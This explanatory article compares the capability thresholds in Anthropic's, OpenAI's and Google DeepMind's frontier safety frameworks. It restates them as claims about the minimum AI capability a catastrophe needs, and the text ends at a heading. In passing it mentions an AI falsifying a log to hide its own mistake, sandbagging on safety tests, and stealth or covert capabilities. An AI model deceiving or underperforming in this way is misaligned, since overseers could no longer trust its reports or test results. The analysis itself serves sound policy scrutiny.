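# What Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's capability thresholds assume about the minimum AI capability a catastrophe needs

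## What the three frameworks are and what a capability threshold does

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop some of the world's most capable AI models. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Each company publishes a document explaining how it will handle the risk that one of its models contributes to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these documents themselves and revise them when they see fit.

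All three frameworks center on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a level of AI ability at which the company says a model needs stronger safeguards, the measures that keep a capable model from causing harm. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users do with it and limit who gets access. It can also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's controls.

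### The versions in force

According to the version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), the company's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed on 24 February 2026. Anthropic then made four smaller revisions in under five months. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has been in effect since 8 July 2026. No later version had been found by early December.

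Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which its parent company, Google, published on 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is significant but not severe. This two-tier scheme was still current in the autumn. Rijo (2026) described it in September in *Google raises security to level 2+*, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on its new frontier model, contains separate assessments against CCLs and TCLs.

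OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, is the oldest of the three texts, dated 15 April 2025. It sets two grades of threshold: High, for models that could significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for models that could open up a danger with no ready precedent. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, after the company's Astra model had neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. News coverage up to early December showed no version 3, and OpenAI was still using the two grades on 5 November, when it rated a new model for finding and exploiting security flaws as Critical (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). OpenAI has already updated its procedures, however. Its post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes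 a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release.

OpenAI has also asked for thresholds that all developers would share. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published on 1 December, summarises a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman. The proposal would require developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI would base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. No threshold now in force works like that, because perplexity tracks general skill and does not directly measure how much a model could help a bomb-maker or a hacker. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes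 that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

### The if-then design

The three companies share a basic rule that once a model reaches a given level of ability, the company must have suitable protections before going further. OpenAI describes the steps in the most detail. Before release, staff run automated tests on the model, and a score set in advance for each test indicates that the model may have reached a threshold. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, and include questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. To learn how much a determined attacker could extract, the testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best software tools they can build around it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what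 the model can do.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or conclude that it needs more evidence from a slower study, such as a laboratory trial or a test by outside experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group reviews a second report on the planned safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and the framework calls for halting development until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

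Astra is the first model to reach the upper grade. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. It applied the designation two weeks after the news of the framework's rewrite and, as far as the public record shows, under the 2025 text.

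Google's procedure is similar, but it adds an "alert threshold" a little below each CCL, so that staff get a warning if a model might reach the CCL before the next full round of testing. After an alert, staff assess the model more closely and make a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. The plan can also include moving the alert threshold, if staff judge that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable.

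A threshold also determines how a company treats models below it. Google considers a model below every CCL and TCL an acceptable risk for further development and release, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harms in question. OpenAI reasoned the same way in 2025, when it wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. If a company sets a threshold too high, it can therefore release a dangerous model without the extra protection.

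Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgement, because the thresholds are described in words and the tests only approximate them. OpenAI weighs "the totality of available evidence", and Google admits that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. In version 2.0 of its framework, from October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and asked its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Clear answers have become harder to get. In the summary of its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds, as thezvi points out in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

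Anthropic can declare a threshold reached without finding that any existing model has reached it. Its threshold for automated research covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company either observes or expects. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Outsiders may read the same evidence differently. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

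The duty to add safeguards also has exceptions based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous system with weaker protection, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether a release is acceptable. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. If Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument in deciding to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the supporting risk report.

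### Terms in which the thresholds are written

Most thresholds for misuse depend on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's or group's chance of completing a harmful task. Uplift is relative to a baseline, the tools people are assumed to have without the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 in 100 biology graduates could complete a dangerous procedure using textbooks and a search engine, and 20 in 100 could do it with a new model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If the baseline also includes last year's chatbots, and 18 in 100 could do it with those, the same model's uplift is only 2 points. The choice of baseline can therefore decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its High threshold on biological and chemical weapons, and Google uses a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example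 of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Propensity means what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. A model might be able to falsify a log file to hide its own mistake but never do so in thousands of trials. The distinction matters most for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google can accept a model that has reached its TCL for stealth if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

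Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument that they are, which others can assess. Google requires one when a model reaches a CCL but not a TCL, and OpenAI has recently introduced safety cases too. For a model with dangerous biological skills, the company might argue in its safety case that an attacker is unlikely to get useful help, because expert testers could rarely get past the model's refusals and only a small group of known customers will have access.

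RAND, an American research organisation, defines the security levels commonly used to rate defences against the theft of model weights. They run from SL1 to SL5, according to the strength of the attacker that the defences should stop. Google recommends "level 2+" for its CCLs on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. This is SL2 with additions such as staff background checks and a round-the-clock response team, aimed at insiders and at well-resourced attackers other than states. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends level 4. Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures RAND lists, so two companies at the same level may have quite different defences.

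### What AI Safety Levels do now

The first two versions of Anthropic's policy used a numbered scale called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At first, an ASL could describe either a model or the safeguards around it. From October 2024, it described only a set of safeguards, and when a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply the corresponding higher set.

Version 3 uses the term more narrowly, to describe the protections on Anthropic's existing models, as Appendix B of the policy explains. "ASL-3 protections", for instance, include programs that screen conversations for weapons-related content, vetted access for users who need an exemption, and payments to outsiders who find ways round the defences. Anthropic found a fixed list of controls too rigid for more capable future models, so it now organises the policy around "capability or usage thresholds". The thresholds include usage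 because danger can also depend on how far people rely on a system and what they give it access to. For each threshold, the policy sets out the argument that a developer ought to be able to make about safety at that point.

Anthropic sets out its own arguments in Risk Reports, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) consists largely of eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. An argument like this is harder for an outsider to check than a list of controls, because the outsider has to judge whether it is persuasive, and Anthropic acknowledges that people may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

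### The thresholds by name

The three companies currently define 17 thresholds between them. Anthropic abbreviates the names of its two weapons thresholds to CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it issues with new models. In Google's threshold names, "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and "ML R&D" stands for machine learning research and development.

| Domain | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
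|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production (CB-1); Novel chemical/biological weapons production (CB-2) | Biological and Chemical: High; Critical | CBRN uplift TCL; CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) |
| Cyberattacks | None | Cybersecurity: High; Critical | Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) |
| Manipulation | None | None | Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory) |
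| Automated AI research | Automated R&D in key domains | AI Self-improvement: High; Critical | ML R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL); ML R&D automation level 1 (CCL) |
| Misaligned systems | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | None | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL |

OpenAI also lists five Research Categories, areas it studies but has not set High or Critical levels for. They are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (performing differently in a safety test than in real use), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

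## How to restate a threshold as a claim about the minimum capability for catastrophe

When a company releases a model without extra protection because the model is below a threshold, it assumes that a particular route to catastrophe (a causal path from an AI system's abilities to a disaster) is not meaningfully open to a model of that ability or to someone using it. This assumption is a prerequisite claim, which evidence can support or undermine. The companies rarely write their thresholds as prerequisite claims, so anyone who wants to test a threshold has to restate it first.

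### Whether the companies make such claims

Google comes closest to making the claim directly. Its staff identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then define a CCL as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to do so. Taken literally, this means a model that lacks any of these capabilities cannot cause severe harm by those paths. Google accepts models below every level for the same reason.

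The claim has limits, because Google's staff may have missed a path or judged it too minor to include. Google also rules out only a substantial contribution by a weaker model, not a small one. The stated minimum applies only to severe harm, since Google's lower tier of levels covers lesser harm.

OpenAI made a similar claim in 2025 about areas like biology and cybersecurity, saying that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks there, even without safeguards. That statement is now out of date for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had followed Astra with a second model at the Critical level, under the same protections. OpenAI relies on safeguards for these two models. For a model below High, the 2025 framework still allows the Safety Advisory Group to recommend no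 further action.

OpenAI also makes a broader claim when it chooses which dangers to track. One of its five criteria is that the harmful outcome must be "net new", meaning that the kind of attacker in question could not cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools and no frontier AI. The other criteria are that the danger is plausible, measurable and severe, and that its harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

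Anthropic claims less, describing its thresholds as levels that "would call for heightened mitigations". This description covers what developers should do at a threshold but leaves open how safe models are below it. Anthropic adds that earlier thresholds with less demanding protections may be sensible for automated research, but does not say this about its other three thresholds. Its Risk Reports also cover every publicly released model, including those that have not reached a threshold.

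Even so, Anthropic has reasoned as if it were making a prerequisite claim. In October 2024, it dropped a commitment to defend its less capable models against distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. It explained that those models had "not yet reached potentially harmful Capability Thresholds".

Other developers also use capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' policies and finds capability thresholds in nine. Meta's are unusually explicit because they are based on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define the thresholds they use to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

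### Necessary, sufficient or early warning

A company can mean different things by a threshold, and different evidence would refute each. It may mean that this level of capability is necessary for the catastrophe, so weaker models are safe. It may mean that the level is sufficient, so a model that reaches it is dangerous unless safeguards stop it. Or it may set the level low on purpose, as an early warning.

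| Reading | Claim | Evidence that would refute it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Below the level, the route is closed or nearly closed | A model below the level substantially helps someone complete the route, or completes it alone | A catastrophe in which nobody used AI |
| Sufficient | At the level, without safeguards, the route is open | People with an unprotected model at the level still fail, because of a step it cannot help with | Harm from a weaker model |
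| Early warning | The level comes before the danger, with enough time to prepare | The danger comes before the level, or too soon after it for safeguards to be ready | A model passes the level and causes no harm |

An early-warning threshold is set below the danger point to leave a margin. It still assumes that a catastrophe needs at least the threshold capability, because it is useful only if weaker models are safe. Google's alert thresholds and OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement are both early warnings. OpenAI describes High as an earlier milestone, by which it must have made significant progress on the safety and security work that the Critical level will require.

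Anthropic has withdrawn a threshold because the sufficient reading of it did not hold. Its 2023 policy treated autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, as a reason to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024, it had concluded that these abilities would not require the stronger safeguards at the level it first considered. That conclusion did not contradict the necessary reading, because Anthropic had found no danger from models below that level.

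A threshold marks the minimum capability for catastrophe only if reaching it is necessary, meaning that no model below it could cause one. The most important evidence is therefore about models below the threshold. If the threshold is not sufficient, meaning that a model could reach it and still be unable to cause a catastrophe, the company applies safeguards that model does not need. This is a less serious error than releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

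Some thresholds are worded so that no evidence could refute the necessary reading. Google's CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies to a model that gives attackers enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". If a model that Google had placed below this level turned out to add that much expected harm, it would by definition have been at the level all along. The claim worth testing is therefore that a model Google assesses as below the level does not add harm on that scale. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is easier to test directly because it describes what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws, separately from the damage that might follow.

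### Five blanks to fill in

Restating a threshold means specifying five things: who acts, what baseline they are compared with, what task they are doing, how much the AI helps or acts on its own, and how much harm results.

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies all of these elements. The person acting is a novice, which OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and the task is to create a known biological or chemical threat. The model has to give "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which means help that makes a real difference compared with the baseline. The harm is a significant rise in the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks with known agents. The prerequisite claim is therefore that a novice using a model below High is not meaningfully more likely to create a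 known biological or chemical weapon than a novice with the tools of 2021, so these models do not significantly increase the risk of such attacks.

Other thresholds are less complete.

| Blank | Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | OpenAI: Cybersecurity, Critical (first of two alternatives) | Google: Cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | The model itself, equipped with tools | Blank |
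| Baseline | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Blank | A world without generative AI |
| Task | Design and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish | Find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, and build working exploits | High-impact cyberattacks |
| Help or autonomy | The model replaces a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds | No human intervention | "Sufficient uplift" |
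| Harm | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Possible catastrophe, for example through hacked military or industrial systems | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

A missing entry changes what counts as evidence. Google's cyber threshold doesn't specify an attacker, so trials with amateurs and trials with a state's hackers would both be relevant, although their results could be very different. OpenAI needs no baseline for a model that works alone, but a reader might still want to know how often skilled humans already achieve the same thing.

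*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises that a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Vague words in an entry, such as "sufficient", "meaningful" and "many", make agreement unlikely unless the company defines them.

Whether a threshold joins its conditions with "or" or "and" affects which systems would count against the claim. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has a second alternative, a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. A model is below Critical only if it can do neither, so a harmful model that could do one of the two would not refute the claim. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems requires all three of heavy reliance on the AI system, extensive access to sensitive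 assets, and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A system that caused the harm with only two of these would count against the claim.

Changing one entry can also reveal a gap between thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for weapons concerns novices and known agents. Its Critical threshold concerns experts who develop novel agents, or a model that completes the whole process without human intervention. An expert who uses a model to produce a known agent fits neither. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a Microsoft level that does describe this case, "medium", at which a model gives some assistance to an expert developing a known threat.

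### What capability leaves out

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI call a model's capability a key risk factor but "an imperfect proxy for risk". They point out that risk also depends on the number, capacity and willingness of malicious users, and on how well society has prepared.

An auditor should therefore ask about intent, access, the number of users, propensity and defences. A model that could help build a weapon adds little danger if nobody who wants a weapon can use the model, but more if anyone can download its weights and strip out the refusals. For misalignment, propensity matters as well as ability. Defences can offset ability. Google recommends only moderate security for models with dangerous cyber skills, partly because it expects automated cyber-defence and social adaptation to limit the damage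 from a stolen model.

The companies consider these factors, but mostly after a model has crossed a threshold. When a model reaches one of Google's misuse levels, staff may consider how widely the company plans to release it and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. Google doesn't do this analysis for a model that hasn't reached any of these levels, even though the numbers of users and attackers matter just as much there.

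OpenAI partly deals with access by retesting when it significantly changes how people can use a model, for example by releasing its weights or allowing fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data. Anthropic includes access in its definition of the threshold for misaligned systems. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, developers must define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities but may add propensities and risk estimates.

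### An example with invented figures

A small calculation shows how much the other factors can matter. All the figures in it are invented. The number of deaths a model adds in an average year is:

added expected deaths = attempts × baseline success × (uplift − 1) × deaths per success

"Attempts" is the number of people or groups who try to carry out an attack each year with the model's help. "Baseline success" is the chance that one attempt succeeds without the model. Uplift here is a ratio, so 1.5 means the model makes success one and a half times as likely. The formula subtracts 1 from the uplift to exclude attacks that would have succeeded anyway.

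Suppose an attack has a 0.1% baseline chance of success and kills 10,000 people if it succeeds. Model A is cheap and popular, and gives modest help. Model B is much more helpful, but few attackers can access it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | 5 |
| Uplift | 1.5 | 5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds with the model | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Added expected deaths a year | 500 | 200 |

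If the company sets its threshold at an uplift of 3, Model B needs stronger safeguards and Model A does not, although Model A adds two and a half times as many deaths. If those safeguards kept nine in ten attackers from getting any help from Model B, the deaths it adds would fall to 20, while Model A's would stay at 500. A model below a threshold based on help per person can therefore add more total risk than a model above it.

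The result depends on the number of attempts. With fewer than 40 a year, Model A would add fewer deaths than Model B. A company could reasonably defend its threshold by arguing that very few people attempt mass murder with biological weapons, but that argument is about intent and would need a separate check. The formula also assumes that the model does not increase the number of attempts. If Model A raised that number from 100 to 120, the added deaths would rise from 500 to 800.

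An observer would learn almost nothing about whether Model A was dangerous from several years without a successful attack, because the chance of a year without one is 86% with the model in use and 90% without it. A controlled trial would be no easier, because researchers would need nearly 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.15% at the usual 5% significance level. Evaluators therefore have to test easier tasks, or parts of the whole task, and infer the rest.

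### Capability thresholds as stand-ins for risk thresholds

A company could avoid the problem in the example by limiting the risk itself. Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a risk threshold and define it by the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, a company might cap how many percentage points its model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

Other industries use limits like this. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In the invented example, a limit of 300 added expected deaths a year would stop Model A and allow Model B, the reverse of what the capability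 threshold did.

The main argument for capability thresholds is that companies can measure a model's capabilities more reliably than its risk. Aviation regulators have long records of flights and failures, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes and would have to guess how many attackers there are and how often they succeed. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. They also warn that a risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, and that someone would have to decide how much risk of mass death to accept in return for AI's benefits.

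The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a "tripwire" capability, which triggers expensive protections only when a model reaches it, so that developers of harmless models do not have to pay for them. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six future capabilities that could deserve preparations and commitments in advance. A tripwire spares only harmless models if the necessary reading is true. Otherwise, a model below the tripwire could already do serious harm, and its developer would not have paid for the protections it needed.

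The objections to capability thresholds start from the same missing information. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. They worried that this would make thresholds too strict, because attackers might lack access or society might strengthen its defences. The example of Models A and B shows that this can also make thresholds too lenient, when many people use a model that helps each of them only a little. Companies may also accept very different levels of risk in different domains without noticing, since thresholds for biology and cyberattacks have no common unit.

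Koessler and colleagues recommend using the two kinds of threshold together. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then build a risk model, which traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed that limit. They want this calculation to inform the choice of threshold but not determine it, at least until risk estimates improve.

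With the invented figures and a limit of 300 added deaths, the capability threshold belongs at an uplift of 1.3 if there are 100 attempts a year and at 7 if there are 5. A company that followed the procedure would therefore have to reconsider its threshold whenever it expected a large change in how many attackers could use its models, such as when it cut prices or released weights.

None of the three frameworks contains a complete risk threshold, although each contains part of one. Google refers to "expected harm", which combines likelihood and severity, but gives no figure for either. OpenAI quantifies the severity of the harm it wants to prevent but not its likelihood. Anthropic recommends that developers show attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, without defining "significantly".

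The shared perplexity limits that OpenAI has proposed measure risk even less directly. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki wants developers to stay within them until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, where lower is better, he put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. He reported that "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics had emerged below 0.8, and he expects more between about 0.68 and 0.7.

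A perplexity limit fills none of the five blanks, because it doesn't specify an attacker, task or harm. Restated as a prerequisite claim, it would mean that no model on the safe side of the limit is capable enough for any route to catastrophe, and a single dangerous model on that side would refute it. Koessler and colleagues discuss a similar measure, the computing power used to train a model, and recommend it only as a first filter for deciding which models need closer examination. Pachocki acknowledges that models that reason step by step before they answer become more capable without any improvement in perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models grew more dangerous.

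## Which routes to catastrophe have a threshold, and how large a harm each framework means

If a company sets no threshold for a route to catastrophe, its framework never requires stronger safeguards for that route, however capable its models become. Leaving a route out therefore also implies a claim about the AI capability it needs. The company may believe that no foreseeable AI ability would make the route possible. It may expect any model that could do so to cross another threshold first, so that safeguards are already in place. Or it may consider the route the responsibility of a government, or of colleagues working under a different policy.

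### How to tell what a missing threshold implies

The best evidence of why a company left a route out of its framework is the reason it gives. If it points to another policy, a law or a monitoring team, it is treating the route as something to be handled outside the framework. Anthropic, for example, leaves concerns outside its framework to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. An auditor can test this claim by finding the other policy and checking whether it would prevent the harm.

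If the company expects models to reach another threshold first, the wording of that threshold usually mentions the missing route. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but Anthropic currently tests only AI research. It argues that AI research is easier to assess, and that automating it could make the other threats develop very quickly. An auditor should ask whether a model could make the missing route possible without crossing this threshold, and whether the safeguards required at the threshold would help.

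Companies rarely claim outright that no foreseeable AI ability would make a given route to catastrophe possible. Google says only that its early research points to four areas where serious risks "may be most likely to arise", and that it keeps looking for others. This implies that other routes are less likely, which is a weaker claim than ruling them out. If a company gives no reason for not setting a threshold for a route, an auditor can only record that.

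| Route | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | No threshold; usage policy | Dropped in 2025; usage rules and monitoring | Exploratory CCL |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research Category | Included in the CBRN levels |
| War between states | Partly covered by the automated research threshold | No threshold | "Structural risks" mentioned under ML R&D |
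| Concentration of power | Partly covered by the automated research threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Gradual disempowerment | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

### How large the harm has to be

A prerequisite claim also depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. A model might be able to help someone kill 50 people but not 50,000, so the minimum capability is lower if smaller disasters count.

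Of the three companies, only OpenAI gives figures for the harm its thresholds are meant to prevent. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It intends the plain meaning of these words and gives no general figure. However, its threshold for novel weapons refers to consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, which killed millions of people.

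Google separates its two tiers by whether the harm is "severe" or only "significant", but the glossary in its framework defines neither word, so an outsider can't tell how many deaths separate them.

Legal definitions include much smaller harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, explains how the company meets California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It uses "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

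| Document | People harmed | Economic damage | Single incident required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No general figure | No figure | No |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* | "Severe", undefined | "Severe", undefined | No |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 dead | $1 billion | Yes, for these figures |

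If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's minimum for severe harm is about 40 times the legal figure for deaths and 200 times the legal figure for economic damage. If a model helped someone carry out a chemical attack that killed 300 people and did little other damage, the attack would exceed the legal figure for deaths but fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and much further short of Anthropic's examples. It would be evidence against the claim that weaker models cannot contribute to disasters of the size the law describes, but it would not directly refute the same claim about disasters that kill thousands.

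The $1 billion legal figure applies to a single incident, so it can exclude harm that builds up slowly. A million small frauds could together cost $200 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although no single fraud would come near $1 billion.

OpenAI's document for regulators also covers more kinds of harm than its Preparedness Framework. The document's four categories are cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation includes election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes, which need not kill anyone.

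### What OpenAI's five criteria leave out

OpenAI tracks a danger in its Preparedness Framework only if it meets five criteria. OpenAI explains only some of its exclusions, so some of the reasoning below is inference from the wording.

OpenAI counts a risk as **plausible** only if it can identify a causal path by which frontier AI enables severe harm. OpenAI says its threat models for long-range autonomy and autonomous replication are immature, so it is only researching these capabilities.

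The **measurable** criterion requires that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm. Nuclear weapons are hard to include because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Slow social change is even harder to include because it depends on how millions of people and firms use many models, which no test of one model can measure. A danger that fails this criterion may be just as likely as one that passes.

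**Severe.** The danger must include a plausible scenario that reaches OpenAI's figures for severe harm. Most fraud, harassment and local influence campaigns would not.

The **net new** test excludes harms that the same kind of actor could already cause without frontier AI. A government can already flood a country with propaganda, so AI help with that would not count unless it greatly increased the scale or cut the cost. If AI let a small group do the same for the price of a chatbot subscription, that harm would count.

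OpenAI's requirement that a harm be **instantaneous or irremediable** excludes harms that build up slowly and that society can still repair. A slow harm still meets this requirement if it can't be repaired. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in capabilities is "potentially irremediable".

A slow loss of human influence could therefore pass the fifth criterion if it became permanent. Measurement would be the larger obstacle. Waiting for an outcome to become irremediable also poses a practical problem, because the best time to act on a slow danger is while people can still reverse it.

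The developers have reasonable grounds for keeping their lists short. OpenAI sets a high minimum level of harm so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms through its other safety work. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on its most important measures against catastrophe. A threshold is most useful when one company can measure the dangerous ability and reduce the danger by adding safeguards to its own model. It works poorly for problems caused by the whole economy's use of AI, because one company's restraint might only send customers to a rival.

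These reasons justify leaving a route out of a framework. They do not show that the route needs more capability than today's models have.

### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI used to track persuasion in its Preparedness Framework but dropped it in April 2025. It said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, without saying which ones they failed, and that many of these risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for standards and laws on labelling the origin of AI-made content. OpenAI mainly implies that society and policies outside the framework should deal with this route.

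A year later, OpenAI included manipulation again in its document for regulators, but without the graded risk tiers it set for the other three categories. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. An influence operation usually consists of many ordinary-looking messages, so the company may learn more from patterns in accounts and posts than from a test of how persuasive the model is.

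Google has a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add harm at severe scale. It labels this level exploratory and says it may change substantially. Google recommends only moderate security for such a model because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI's fifth criterion also concerns speed and remedies, but OpenAI uses it to decide whether to track a danger at all rather than to choose a level of protection.

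Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation or for cyberattacks. It deals with manipulation in its usage policy, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*. From 12 November 2026, a new section of that policy brings together the rules against deceptive campaigns. It forbids users from hiding who is behind a message, amplifying content through fake accounts, or building tools for influence operations.

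#### Experiments against expert persuaders

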